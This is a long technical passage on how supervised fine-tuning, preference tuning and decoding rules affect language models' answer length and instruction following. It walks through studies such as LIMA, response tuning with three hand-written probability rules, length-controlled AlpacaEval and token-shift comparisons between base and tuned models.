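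On a second set of 240 prompts, the base model averaged 185 words and the tuned model 191. The sampling settings may partly explain the difference from the first set, but this is a guess because the prompts also differed. For the first set, the software used nucleus sampling with p = 0.9, which can exclude an improbable end-of-sequence (EOS) token. For the second, it sampled from all tokens.

Counts like these include both the answer and the overrun. Suppose three models answer "Why is the sky blue?" with a limit of 600 tokens. The numbers are invented.

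| Model | Answer | Overrun | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 560 | 600 |
| After SFT on short answers | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| After SFT on long answers | 180 | 0 | 180 |

SFT on long answers cuts the total number of generated tokens by 70% but makes the answer itself four and a half times as long. If the limit were 2,000 tokens, the base model would generate 2,000 tokens, and its answer would still be 40 tokens long.

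Nothing in the SFT loss favours short answers. Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, split the loss for each token into a part about stopping and a part about wording. If *p* is the probability of stopping at some position and *q* is the probability of the next token *z* given that the model doesn't stop, then

$$-\log p_\theta(z) = -\log(1-p) - \log q(z)$$

The EOS at the end of the response contributes −log *p* instead. If *p* were the same at all *n* positions, including the one for EOS, the stopping part of the loss would be

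$$-(n-1)\log(1-p) - \log p$$

The loss is lowest at *p* = 1/*n*, and a model that stops with that probability writes *n* tokens on average. For a whole dataset, *n* is the average response length. A real model's *p* depends on the question and on what it has written so far, but the loss still pulls the length of its answers towards that of the examples.

### Longer examples

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Long Is More for Alignment*, chose SFT data by response length alone. They took the 1,000 examples with the longest responses from each of two datasets, Alpaca (52,000 examples) and Evol-Instruct (70,000). For comparison, they took the 1,000 examples from each dataset that GPT-3.5-Turbo scored highest for quality. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on each 1,000-example set.

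The table shows results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of 805 instructions in which GPT-4 Turbo judges each answer against one of its own. Lengths are in characters.

| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Average output | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, all | 52,000 | 586 | 2.74% |
| Alpaca, highest scores | 1,000 | 745 | 2.69% |
| Alpaca, longest | 1,000 | 1,810 | 3.16% |
| Evol-Instruct, all | 70,000 | 850 | 3.44% |
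| Evol-Instruct, highest scores | 1,000 | 1,156 | 4.32% |
| Evol-Instruct, longest | 1,000 | 1,866 | 4.09% |
| LIMA | 1,000 | 1,360 | 2.74% |

The two sets of 1,000 Alpaca examples give the cleanest comparison, because the source, the number of examples and the training settings are the same. Choosing the longest responses for training made the output more than twice as long.

Some of that output probably came from answers that ran on to the token limit. When Zhao and colleagues raised the limit from 2,048 to 4,096 tokens, the average output for the longest Alpaca examples rose from 1,810 to 2,290 characters, so the old limit must have cut some outputs off. At four characters per token, each of these could have added at most about 8,200 characters, so at least 6% of the outputs ran on. Without them, the average would be about 1,400 characters or less, which is still nearly twice the average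 for the examples with the highest scores.

Output length depends only partly on the average length of the training responses. LIMA's training responses average 443 tokens, about ten times Alpaca's 45, but the LIMA model's output was only 2.3 times as long as the Alpaca model's. The question evidently also affects length, and most of Alpaca's questions need only a short answer.

In a separate comparison on 1,030 new instructions, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on the longest Alpaca examples in 46.3% of cases and the LIMA model in 28.3%, and the rest were ties. GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers, so Zhao and colleagues ran several checks, which indicate that the long examples improved more than length. In one, they blocked EOS for the first 150 tokens in the models with shorter answers, and these models still lost. This is weak evidence, because forcing a model to continue after it has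 finished answering adds unneeded text. In a better check, they used prompts to bring the answers of two Mistral models to similar lengths, and the model trained on long examples still won. Human raters told to ignore length also preferred answers from the model trained on long examples to those from the model trained on the full Alpaca set, in 71.0% of 425 judgements. When GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote the 1,000 long responses to improve them, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 3.16% to 6.00%, although the model's output became slightly shorter.

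SFT data can also limit how long an answer gets. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed every response above a certain length from a set of 180,000 chat examples. They fine-tuned the same 9-billion-parameter base model on each version of the data and asked it for articles of up to 4,000 words.

| Longest response in the data | Share of examples kept | Longest output |
|---|---|---|
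| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The stopping probability explains this ceiling. If no training response passes 500 words, every response that gets close to 500 is about to end, so the model learns to make EOS very likely there. A hand-written rule that raises the probability of EOS as the response grows works similarly. The ceiling appeared even though the base model had seen much longer texts in pretraining. When Bai and colleagues added 6,000 examples of 2,000 to 32,000 words to the full dataset, the outputs passed 10,000 words.

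### Loss on the instructions

The usual loss mask excludes the prompt, so the model learns to predict only the response. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) also trained the model to predict the instruction, but not the template's markers. This helped most when the instructions were long and the responses short, or when there were few examples. The table gives average lengths in tokens and win rates against an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, for fine-tuned versions of Llama 2. The first two datasets are selections from larger collections of tasks.

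| Dataset | Instruction | Response | Win rate, response loss only | Win rate, loss on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less MMLU Chat | 217 | 8 | 4.42% | 9.78% |
| Less Tydiqa | 147 | 25 | 5.12% | 10.10% |
| LIMA | 42 | 443 | 33.06% | 32.94% |

Less MMLU Chat has 13,533 examples but only about 112,000 response tokens, compared with 2.9 million instruction tokens. Shi and colleagues argue that a model trained on so few response tokens soon overfits, and that training on the instructions too reduces this by giving the model more to learn. On LIMA, adding the instructions raised the loss on the training responses from 1.37 to 1.45 and lowered the loss on responses from another dataset from 1.32 to 1.17. But the model's win rate didn't improve, so less overfitting doesn't always produce answers that a judge prefers.

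The change had no consistent effect on output length. With samples of different sizes from Tulu V2, a large mixed dataset, both methods produced outputs of similar length. The split loss would suggest this, because the model learns where an answer ends only from the responses. Learning to write instructions might also make a model more likely to add follow-up questions. Shi and colleagues didn't count these, but the similar lengths give no sign of a large increase.

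### Preference tuning

Early preference tuning often made answers longer. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people prefer, then adjust the fine-tuned model so that its answers score higher. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied this effect on length in three settings, using automatic preference labels in one and votes from a question-and-answer site in another. They compared each model before and after RLHF, and also tried a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length.

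| | General questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens after SFT | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, normal reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the SFT model, length reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The third row comes from sorting answers into groups of similar length and comparing rewards within each group. On general questions, nearly all of the improvement in reward came from writing more. The length reward also did about as well as the normal reward with the automatic judges, though they may have favoured longer answers. Length alone can't explain this, because picking the longest of eight answers from the SFT model won only 48% of comparisons on general questions, even though those answers were longer than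 those from the model trained with the length reward. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving too far from the SFT model helped by discouraging repetitive text.

Singhal and colleagues traced most of the bias toward longer answers to the reward models, which relied heavily on length even though the longer answer was preferred in only 56% to 63% of the training pairs. When they balanced the lengths in the technical pairs, RLHF produced answers of 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model, so preference tuning doesn't have to make answers longer. Judges preferred these shorter answers to the ones from normal RLHF in 57% of comparisons.

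Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can produce long answers without preference tuning. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, the chat version of Llama 2, which Meta trained with about 3 million preference judgements, averaged 1,479 characters per answer. The same base model gave longer answers after SFT on only the 1,000 longest Alpaca examples.

### Correcting a judge's preference for length

If judges prefer longer answers, developers can raise a model's score by making it wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues tested this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) by changing only the prompt. GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons with its own normal answers when asked to be concise, and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

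Their *length-controlled win rate* estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For each model, they fit a formula to the judge's decisions:

$$P(\text{win}) = \operatorname{logistic}\left(\theta + \phi\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\right) + \psi\gamma_x\right)$$

The logistic function, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵘ), turns any number *u* into a probability. θ is the model's quality relative to the baseline, and ψγₓ adjusts for the difficulty of instruction *x*. The middle term accounts for length. In it, Δ is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the result. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. The corrected score is the average probability over all instructions when Δ is set to zero.

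Suppose θ is −0.4, φ is 1, the difficulty term is zero, and the answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The formula gives a 59% chance of winning. Without the length term, the chance is 40%, so the extra length made the weaker model look like the stronger one.

With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo scored 41.9% for concise answers and 51.6% for detailed ones, a much smaller gap. An older version of GPT-4 that gave short answers rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places in the ranking. The correlation with a large public ranking based on human votes increased from 0.94 to 0.98.

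The correction doesn't remove every effect of length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* varied the length requested from a single model, and the model's corrected score ranged from 23% to 29%. Some of that difference may be deserved, because a very short answer can leave out something useful. The formula can't separate a judge's bias from a real benefit of the added text.

### Unnecessary length in recent models

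In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) measured how much 76 models wrote beyond a minimal answer. Their 304 prompts were unclear messages, simple factual questions and requests for one line of code. Each model's score was the average of its median number of extra characters in the three categories. GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest score at 22.7, while GPT-4 scored 51.2 and GPT-5.2 scored 86.8. Newer models tended to score higher, but the correlation between release date and score was weak, at 0.21.

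When asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote only "Jupiter", while three models from 2025 added its diameter and other facts. These additions are overrun, like the extra sentence about Lima, but the web pages in the Baidu model's output had a different cause. The newer models can end a response, but they have learned to follow a short answer with an explanation.

Longer tasks show a similar pattern. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), expert answers averaged 536 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320 and GPT-5.5 about 990. Much of the extra text consisted of headings, background and undisputed points. Models that wrote longer answers were generally more accurate, but GPT-5.5 scored second highest with some of the shortest answers. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), average output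 on benchmark questions has grown about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold a year for reasoning models.

These measurements cover only finished models, so they can't show which training stage added the text. The experiments that separate the stages suggest that SFT brings answers closer to the length of its examples, and that preference tuning then makes them longer or shorter, depending on what its reward favours. GPT-3.5-Turbo also went through preference tuning, so its short answers are another sign that this stage doesn't always make models wordy.

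### Teaching a model to stop sooner

Developers can train a model to follow a length limit. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* did this with preference tuning, by adding word limits to existing pairs of answers. When only the better answer exceeded the limit, the shorter one became the preferred answer. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, this reduced the share of responses over the limit from 65.8% to 7.1%. Changing when generation stops can also shorten answers, without any training. *Say Less, Mean Better* (2026) used this method to cut the number of generated tokens by 47.6% across three models.

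SFT on shorter examples also shortens answers, but it can make the model less accurate. Brown and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B, a reasoning model that often keeps checking an answer it has already found. They interrupted its reasoning at many points to ask for an answer, and found the first point after which the answer no longer changed. They fine-tuned one version of the model on reasoning cut off at that point, and another on the shortest correct solution to each problem. Their own method, Settle, trained only the choice between ending the reasoning and continuing, with a penalty that kept the model's other predictions close to the original model's.

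| Training | Accuracy on MATH-500 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.89% | about 4,800 |
| SFT on shortest correct solutions | 94.13% | 4,493 |
| SFT on reasoning cut at the stable answer | 87.45% | 2,345 |
| Settle, weaker push to stop | 94.38% | about 2,900 |
| Settle, stronger push to stop | 93.61% | 2,355 |

SFT on the cut reasoning produced outputs of almost the same length as the stronger version of Settle, but was 6.16 percentage points less accurate. SFT trained the model to imitate every word of the reasoning, including reasoning that led to wrong answers. A strong penalty for moving away from the original model raised SFT's accuracy to 92.96%, but the outputs grew to 3,884 tokens. Settle depended even more on its penalty. Without it, the model repeated the token that ends its reasoning or never gave a final answer, and accuracy fell to 0.03%.

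## Instruction following from answers alone, from poems alone and from three hand-written rules

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how much of ordinary SFT they could remove and still have a base model follow instructions. First they removed the instructions from the training data. Then they trained on a single kind of task, such as writing poems. Finally they skipped training and adjusted a base model's probabilities with three hand-written rules.

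The opponent in every test was the same base model after ordinary SFT on LIMA's instructions and responses. GPT-4 compared the two models' answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. The results are length-controlled win rates, so 50% means the answers were equally good. All models used greedy decoding, and the trained models' results are averages over five runs.

A win rate is the share of comparisons that a model's answers win, not the share of instructions it follows, so a model can answer sensibly and still lose every comparison to better answers. Hewitt and colleagues found that typical base-model output won a low single-digit percentage of comparisons, while models that gave reasonable responses won more, for example over 10%.

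Hewitt and colleagues used Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. OLMo is the weaker model, but its developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining. They couldn't be sure of this for Llama 2, and their results would be much less surprising if the base model had already been trained on questions with answers.

### Training on the answers alone

*Response tuning* keeps LIMA's responses and a chat template but leaves the instruction's place empty. For *k* responses *yᵢ*, the loss is

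$$L_{\text{RT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid \text{empty instruction}\big)$$

Ordinary SFT masks the instruction out of the loss, so it and response tuning both train the model to predict the same tokens, including the EOS at the end of each response. They differ only in the context for each prediction. In response tuning, for example, the model trains on a tiramisu recipe without the request for one, so nothing in the data connects a response to an instruction.

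John Hewitt writes in a blog post about the work that the first run was a check within another project, which Hewitt expected to produce a nonsense model. The results were quite different:

| Base model | Win rate without tuning | Win rate after response tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2.4% | 43.3% |
| OLMo-7B | 4.7% | 43.7% |

As an invented example of how this could work, suppose a base model is given the question about Peru's capital. It assigns 1% to the correct answer, 0.01% to a response to a different request, and the rest to text that isn't a response, such as more questions. Response tuning then multiplies the weight of everything that looks like a response by 10,000, whatever the question was.

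| Continuation | Base probability | New weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lima." | 1% | 100 | 98.0% |
| "Bake for 20 minutes." | 0.01% | 1 | 1.0% |
| Anything else | 98.99% | 0.99 | 1.0% |

Before tuning, the correct answer was 100 times as probable as the baking instruction. Tuning made both more probable but kept that ratio, so the tuned model favors the correct answer because the base model already did. If the base model had given the two responses equal probability, the tuned model would have written about baking half the time.

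Hewitt and colleagues tested for this preference directly. They took instructions from the Alpaca dataset and compared the probability of each instruction's own response with that of a response to another, randomly chosen instruction. They call it the *response ranking capability* when the model gives the right response the higher probability:

$$p_\theta(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction}) > p_\theta(\text{response}' \mid \text{instruction})$$

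A model without any preference would pass in about half of the pairs.

| Model | Base | After instruction tuning on LIMA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| OLMo-7B | 74.5% | 74.3% |

Instruction tuning didn't improve the ranking and slightly lowered Llama's score. The base models could already match responses to instructions, although both ranked responses might be far too improbable for greedy decoding to produce.

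The test is fairly easy in one way, since a model can pass by telling a text about baking from a text about Peru, without favouring true answers over false ones. It is also noisy, because long texts are nearly always less probable than short ones, so a short response to the wrong instruction can be more probable than a long response to the right one. The base models may therefore match responses to instructions better than their scores of 80.4% and 74.5% suggest.

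Two other things could have helped response tuning. The template labels the turns with the words "user" and "assistant", which suggest a conversation. Hewitt and colleagues replaced these labels with A and B, retrained both Llama models, and got a win rate of 41.8%. Responses also sometimes begin by restating the question, which puts part of the instruction back into the training data. GPT-4 found 99 such responses among the 1,030 in their copy of LIMA and rewrote them without the restatement. Response-tuned OLMo then won 43.3%, though the five runs varied more than before. Many other responses still make it easy to guess the question, but that alone can't teach a model to read the question from its usual place in the template.

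Instruction tuning was still better. Another small sign of a difference is that, according to file names in the published code, the chosen Llama model trained for 15 passes over the data with instructions but only five without them. This may be because longer training on responses alone starts to weaken the model's use of the instruction, but checking that would require the win rates after each number of passes.

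An, Kim and Kim (2024) also tried response tuning in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. Their models responded to a wide range of instructions, much as instruction-tuned versions did.

An and colleagues also found that response-tuned models could learn to recognise and reject unsafe requests. This is a harder test of the idea, because the model has to refuse some requests and answer others. But a refusal often mentions what it refuses, so the responses can contain some information about which requests to reject.

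### Training on one kind of task

Response tuning still exposes the model to a wide range of good responses, and the model may need that range to learn what an answer looks like. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning on five narrow datasets, this time with the prompts included.

| Training data | Examples | Prompt | Response | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 2.4% | 4.7% |
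| GSM | 1,000 | School mathematics problem | Worked solution | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poetry | 571 | "Write a poem called" and a title | Poem | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| MBPP | 374 | Request for a short program | Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | "Recipe for" and a dish | Ingredients, then steps | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess | 1,000 | Two players' ratings | Moves of a game | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The last two columns are win rates against the model trained on LIMA. Training on four of the five datasets raised these rates well above the base model's. The model trained only on poems mostly gave ordinary answers to other requests, rather than answering in verse. Its answers were worse than those of the response-tuned models, so training on a wide range of responses does help.

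Some habits from training did carry over. When asked how the US states got their names, the model trained on recipes opened with a hyphen, like the ingredient lists in its training data, and then gave a somewhat coherent answer. Solutions in GSM end with four hash signs and the numerical answer. The model trained on them added this ending to most of its other answers, even when a number made no sense.

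The hash signs are useful evidence about stopping. In the training data, EOS always follows the final number, so the model had learned a complete way to end a text and used it far outside mathematics. Hewitt and colleagues measured how similar each LIMA instruction was to the GSM problems, and how similar the model's response was to GSM solutions. The model used GSM's style and notation on instructions that closely resembled the training problems, but on most others it kept little of that style except the ending.

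A possible explanation is that training changes some behavior only after certain prompts, such as writing verse after a poem title, and other behavior after any prompt, such as producing a response and ending it. Only the second kind of change would affect the answer to a question about US states. This is a guess, and Hewitt's blog post also leaves the cause open.

The chess models are the exception, because almost all of their outputs were chess games, whatever the instruction. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this is partly because chess games begin in so few ways, often with "1. e4". A model can learn to predict that opening with near certainty without using the prompt. Under greedy decoding it then writes the opening after every instruction, and once it has written "1. e4", a game is the only sensible continuation. Forcing the chess model to begin with a different word would test this. If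 it then answered normally, that would show that it can follow instructions but its usual first few tokens prevent it from doing so.

*UniMaia* (2026), another chess experiment, describes a system that steers a chess program with written instructions. When its language model was trained further to predict moves directly, it followed requests for particular openings well but did much worse on two other tests. The setting is too different for this result to explain Hewitt and colleagues' finding, but it fits the idea that training on moves alone can make a model worse at using instructions.

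The prompts don't have to be requests. Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, used the first half of a random web text as the prompt and had GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4-Turbo write the rest. Base models fine-tuned on this data also gained some ability to follow instructions. This is surprising because base models already continue web texts. But chat models wrote these continuations, and the fine-tuned models may have learned their style as well as the task.

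A model fine-tuned only to write recipes may still answer all kinds of other requests, even if the company that fine-tuned it assumes it won't. Hewitt and colleagues therefore advise testing such a model as thoroughly as a general chatbot.

### Three rules and no training

If so many kinds of training lead to instruction following, the necessary change to the base model might be simple. Lin and colleagues had already found that a base model would have made 77.7% of a tuned model's token choices, but the remaining choices may be hard to specify. Hewitt and colleagues compare the problem to chess, where a weak program may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but finding the right replacements for the other 5% can be very hard.

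They therefore tried to write the change by hand. Their rules give every token *w* a score *r*(*w*, *x*), where *x* is the text so far. A softmax turns the scores into a probability distribution, which is then multiplied by the base model's:

$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

*Z*(*x*) is the sum of the products over all tokens, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. The base model gives a token with score *z* a probability proportional to *eᶻ*, and the rules give a token with score *r* a probability proportional to *eʳ*, so the product is proportional to *eᶻ⁺ʳ*. Multiplying the distributions is therefore the same as adding the rules' scores to the base model's scores, and a token needs reasonable support from both to become likely.

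The first rule adds a bonus to EOS that grows with the length of the response, from nothing at the start to almost 15 at 249 tokens:

$$r_{\text{EOS}} = 15 \times \frac{\text{tokens in the response}}{250}$$

The second rule changes the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts at every step. It lowers the characters in the template's markers by 4, because the base model tended to repeat the template. It lowers "I" by 5, "We" by 3 and "should" by 6, because the base model used such words to refuse or hedge. It lowers "What" by 3 according to the paper, but by 5 in the published code. It raises seven tokens by 1 each: the line break, the exclamation mark and five used for lists, headings and spacing.

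The third rule subtracts 1.5 from the score of every token that has already appeared. Hewitt added it after noticing that the base model often wrote a reasonable first sentence and then kept producing variations on it.

The three-token example from the first section shows how the rules combine. The model has just written "The capital of Peru is Lima." Suppose the response is seven tokens long at this point. The model then writes another sentence of ten tokens, beginning with "It", and we assume the base probabilities are the same at the end of that sentence. "What" loses 5 because it is on the list and another 1.5 because it already appeared in the question.

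| Next token | Base model | With the rules, after 7 tokens | With the rules, after 17 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It" | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.17 |
| "What" | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| EOS | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.83 |

Greedy decoding adds one sentence about Lima and then stops. The base model would have kept choosing "It".

With all three rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons with the model trained on LIMA, slightly more than the best of the single-task Llama models. The rules closed just under half of the gap between the base model's 2.4% and an even 50%. The rules contain no information about recipes or states, so all the subject-specific content in the answers came from the base model.

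### How the EOS bonus ends a response

Suppose the base model gives EOS a probability of 0.1% at some point in the response and the other scores don't change. The bonus *b* then multiplies the odds of EOS by *eᵇ*.

| Tokens in the response | Bonus | Odds multiplied by | Probability of EOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |
| 50 | 3 | 20 | 2% |
| 100 | 6 | 403 | 29% |
| 150 | 9 | 8,103 | 89% |
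| 200 | 12 | 162,755 | 99% |

The bonus grows steadily, but its effect on the probability is concentrated between about 75 and 150 tokens.

A crude rule can stop in reasonable places because a real model's probability of EOS changes from token to token. Greedy decoding chooses EOS once the bonus exceeds the logarithm of the ratio between the most likely token's probability and that of EOS. At the end of a sentence, the most likely token might have a probability of 30% and EOS 1%. EOS then needs a bonus of ln 30, or 3.4, which the rule reaches after 57 tokens. In the middle of a phrase, the most likely token might have a probability of 90% and EOS one in ten million. EOS would then need a bonus of 16, which the rule never gives. The rule roughly sets how long the response can be, and the base model's EOS probabilities determine exactly where it stops.

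The rule works badly for answers that should be very short. After "Lima." the bonus is only about 0.1, which raises the odds of EOS by about 13%. A base model that was going to add more text will almost certainly still do so. The rule therefore limits overrun to a few sentences but can't make a model give a one-word answer.

It also can't produce long answers. According to a comment in the code, every response ended before 250 tokens, whereas LIMA's training responses average 443. This kept a bug from having any effect. The code mistakenly removes the EOS bonus, which pushes the response to stop, from 250 tokens until the response passes 1,024.

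### The penalty also covers the question

According to the paper, the third rule penalises words already in the response. The published code applies the penalty to every token after the marker that opens the user's turn, including the instruction and the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

The difference matters because the base model often fails by repeating the question or writing another one like it. GPT-3's request about gravity took most of its words from the moon-landing prompt. A penalty of 1.5 divides a token's odds by about 4.5, and it would have applied to nearly every word of that request. The penalty also affects good answers, which often need to repeat the question's words. In "The capital of Peru is Lima", it applies to "capital", "of", "Peru" and "is".

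The penalty also outweighs one of the other rules. The second rule adds 1 to the line break's score to encourage formatting, but the template always contains a line break after the instruction. The penalty therefore applies to the line break from the first token of the response, and the net change to its score is −0.5.

The third rule can prevent a repetition loop but can't reliably end one, because it subtracts the same 1.5 whether a token has appeared once or 50 times. In the earlier example about Chile, subtracting 1.5 from the score of another copy would leave it well below the question about Bolivia after the first copy, and still below it after two. After three, another copy would score higher despite the penalty, and the loop would continue until the EOS bonus ended it.

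### Removing one rule at a time

| Rules applied to Llama-2-7B | Win rate |
|---|---|
| All three | 24.4% |
| Without the fixed changes to 15 tokens | 16.3% |
| Without the penalty on used tokens | 14.3% |
| Without the EOS bonus | 10.4% |
| None | 2.4% |

Removing the EOS bonus lowered the win rate the most, by 14.0 percentage points to 10.4%. The drop would probably have been larger without a limit on response length. Hewitt and colleagues explain in their code documentation that they limited the models without the EOS bonus to 512 new tokens because these largely didn't stop, and that the limit improved their win rates.

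The three losses add up to 32.2 points, but the rules together gained only 22.0, so each rule must help more when the others are present. This makes sense, since it doesn't help much to stop after 100 tokens if the model used them to copy the template, or to open with a good sentence if hundreds of unwanted words follow.

The table has no result for the EOS bonus without the other two rules, so it doesn't show how much stopping would achieve alone. Removing the third rule's penalty lets the model both repeat its own words and echo the question, and either could explain the loss of 10.1 points. Restricting the penalty to the response, as the paper describes it, would separate these two effects with a small change to the code.

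### How good the answers were

Hewitt and colleagues print three of the rule-based model's answers, which they did not select for quality, and judge only one really good, an explanation of how to play kickball that begins "Sure!" When asked for famous actors who started on Broadway, the model produced an introduction to a list of actors, followed by titles of shows and films. Its answer about the states' names began with the country's size, population and first European settlers. Both outputs look like answers and stay near the subject, but neither begins by answering the question. Hewitt and colleagues say many of the other responses were more reasonable, but a win rate of 24.4% is consistent with many poor ones, especially since the comparison was with only a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples.

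Hewitt and colleagues chose the rules and their weights by hand, using a separate set of 56 instructions. The rules therefore weren't fitted to the test instructions, but they were still fitted to one model, Llama-2-7B. The list of words reflects that model's habits, and the code identifies the words by that model's token numbers, so it wouldn't work on OLMo without changes. They report no test of the rules on a second model. Response tuning and most of the single-task results have better support because they also held for OLMo.

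The chat template was present throughout and may have been necessary for the improvement, though it can't explain it alone, since the rules had to suppress the base model's tendency to copy the template. AlShikh and colleagues found that a short label at the end of the prompt greatly increased the share of answer-like responses, so the rules might have achieved much less after a plain question. The test with A and B labels doesn't settle this, because it used response tuning, which trains the model on the new labels.

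The experiment with the three rules shows that a simple change to the output probabilities can be enough for rough instruction following. It doesn't show what fine-tuning does inside a network, and training may produce a completely different change. Hewitt's answer to whether training on a single task teaches the model these same rules is "Probably not."

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, looked for the shortest programs that would bring a base model to a given score, counting any prompts, training data or new parameters as part of the program. The shortest programs used compressed prompts and generally brought modest gains. On IFEval, a test of instructions that software can check, the models reached their best scores with programs of slightly more than 1.25 megabytes. The team didn't test Hewitt and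 colleagues' three rules, which take up a few kilobytes of Python at most, but their results suggest that such a short program would bring a partial gain.

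## Comparing base and tuned models token by token

Hewitt and colleagues wrote their changes to a base model by hand, while Lin and colleagues compared finished models to find the changes that training makes. They had a tuned model answer a question and checked at every token whether its base model would have chosen the same one.

The tuned model first answers question *q* with greedy decoding, which gives the tokens *o₁*, *o₂* and so on. At each position *t*, the base model then reads the question and the tuned model's answer up to that point, and gives every possible next token a probability. The *base rank* of the tuned model's token is its place in the base model's list:

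$$\eta_t = 1 + \#\big\{w : p_{\text{base}}(w \mid q, o_{<t}) > p_{\text{base}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\big\}$$

*Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts* (2023), the project's web page, calls a position *unshifted* if the tuned model's token is the base model's top choice, *marginal* if it ranks second or third, and *shifted* if it ranks fourth or lower. Over 1,000 instructions, 77.7% of Llama-2-chat's tokens were at unshifted positions and 92.2% were in the base model's top three, leaving 7.8% at shifted positions.

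One of the questions was who created Superman. Llama-2-chat named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, "two American comic book artists and writers". After "comic book", the two models gave these probabilities:

| Next token | Base model | Llama-2-chat |
|---|---|---|
| "writers" | 58.21% | 45.42% |
| "cre" (as in "creators") | 16.42% | 3.29% |
| "artists" | 13.19% | 48.35% |

"Artists" has a base rank of 3, so the position is marginal, but either word would have worked. The shifted positions mostly held words that set the tone or structure of an answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or that begin a refusal. Words that carried facts were mostly at unshifted positions. After "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could often complete the answer by itself.

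The shifts were also concentrated near the beginning of the answer. The average base rank dropped below 5 soon after the fifth token, and the base model gave the tuned model's tokens increasingly high probabilities as it went on. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reports the same decline for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

### Models with and without preference tuning

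Llama-2-chat went through both SFT and preference tuning, so its results can't show what SFT does alone. Lin and colleagues therefore added two models that had only SFT: Vicuna, which also started from Llama 2, and Mistral-Instruct. In all three pairs, 5% to 7% of the tokens were shifted, and the same words shifted often, including "However", "cannot" and "Here". (The range is slightly below the 7.8% implied by the other figures, and Lin and colleagues don't explain the difference.)

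SFT is therefore enough to produce the pattern. The comparison doesn't show what preference tuning added to Llama-2-chat, because Vicuna's SFT used different examples. Measuring that would require a copy of Llama-2-chat from just before its preference tuning.

The shifted words also depend on the training data. *The Imitation Game* (2026) used the same method on models trained for reasoning and found that SFT shifted more tokens than reinforcement learning. Many of the tokens SFT shifted came from the wording of the training tasks, such as "requested", "allowed" and "grid". Similarly, SFT on assistants' answers teaches "Thank you" because those answers contain the phrase.

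Comparing token ranks misses some changes in probability. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, looking only at positions where the two models' probabilities differed strongly. At about 30% of these positions, both models had the same top token. Lin and colleagues' method would count such a position as unshifted.

### How much agreement is 77.7%?

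At each position in this test, the base model predicts the next token from the tuned model's text, even if it would have chosen different tokens earlier. If the models agreed with probability 0.777 at each position, independently of the other positions, the base model would write the first ten tokens of the tuned answer on its own 8% of the time, and the first 20 tokens 0.6% of the time. The real figures are probably lower, since the models agree least at the beginning.

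Hewitt and colleagues also point out that the remaining 22.3% is not negligible, since it comes to about 56 tokens in a 250-token answer. In their chess comparison, 95% agreement still leaves about two moves that differ in a 40-move game, and two bad moves are enough to lose.

In one of Lin and colleagues' examples, the models were asked whether Facebook had changed its name. Mistral-Instruct began its answer with "No", while the base model, given a suitable prompt, began with "Yes" and named Meta. The rest of each answer follows from its first word, so a single token can separate a true answer from a false one. The high agreement between base and tuned models is good evidence that the base model can supply most of an answer's content once the answer has begun well, but the number of changed tokens doesn't measure how much the changes matter.

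### One stopping token in 250

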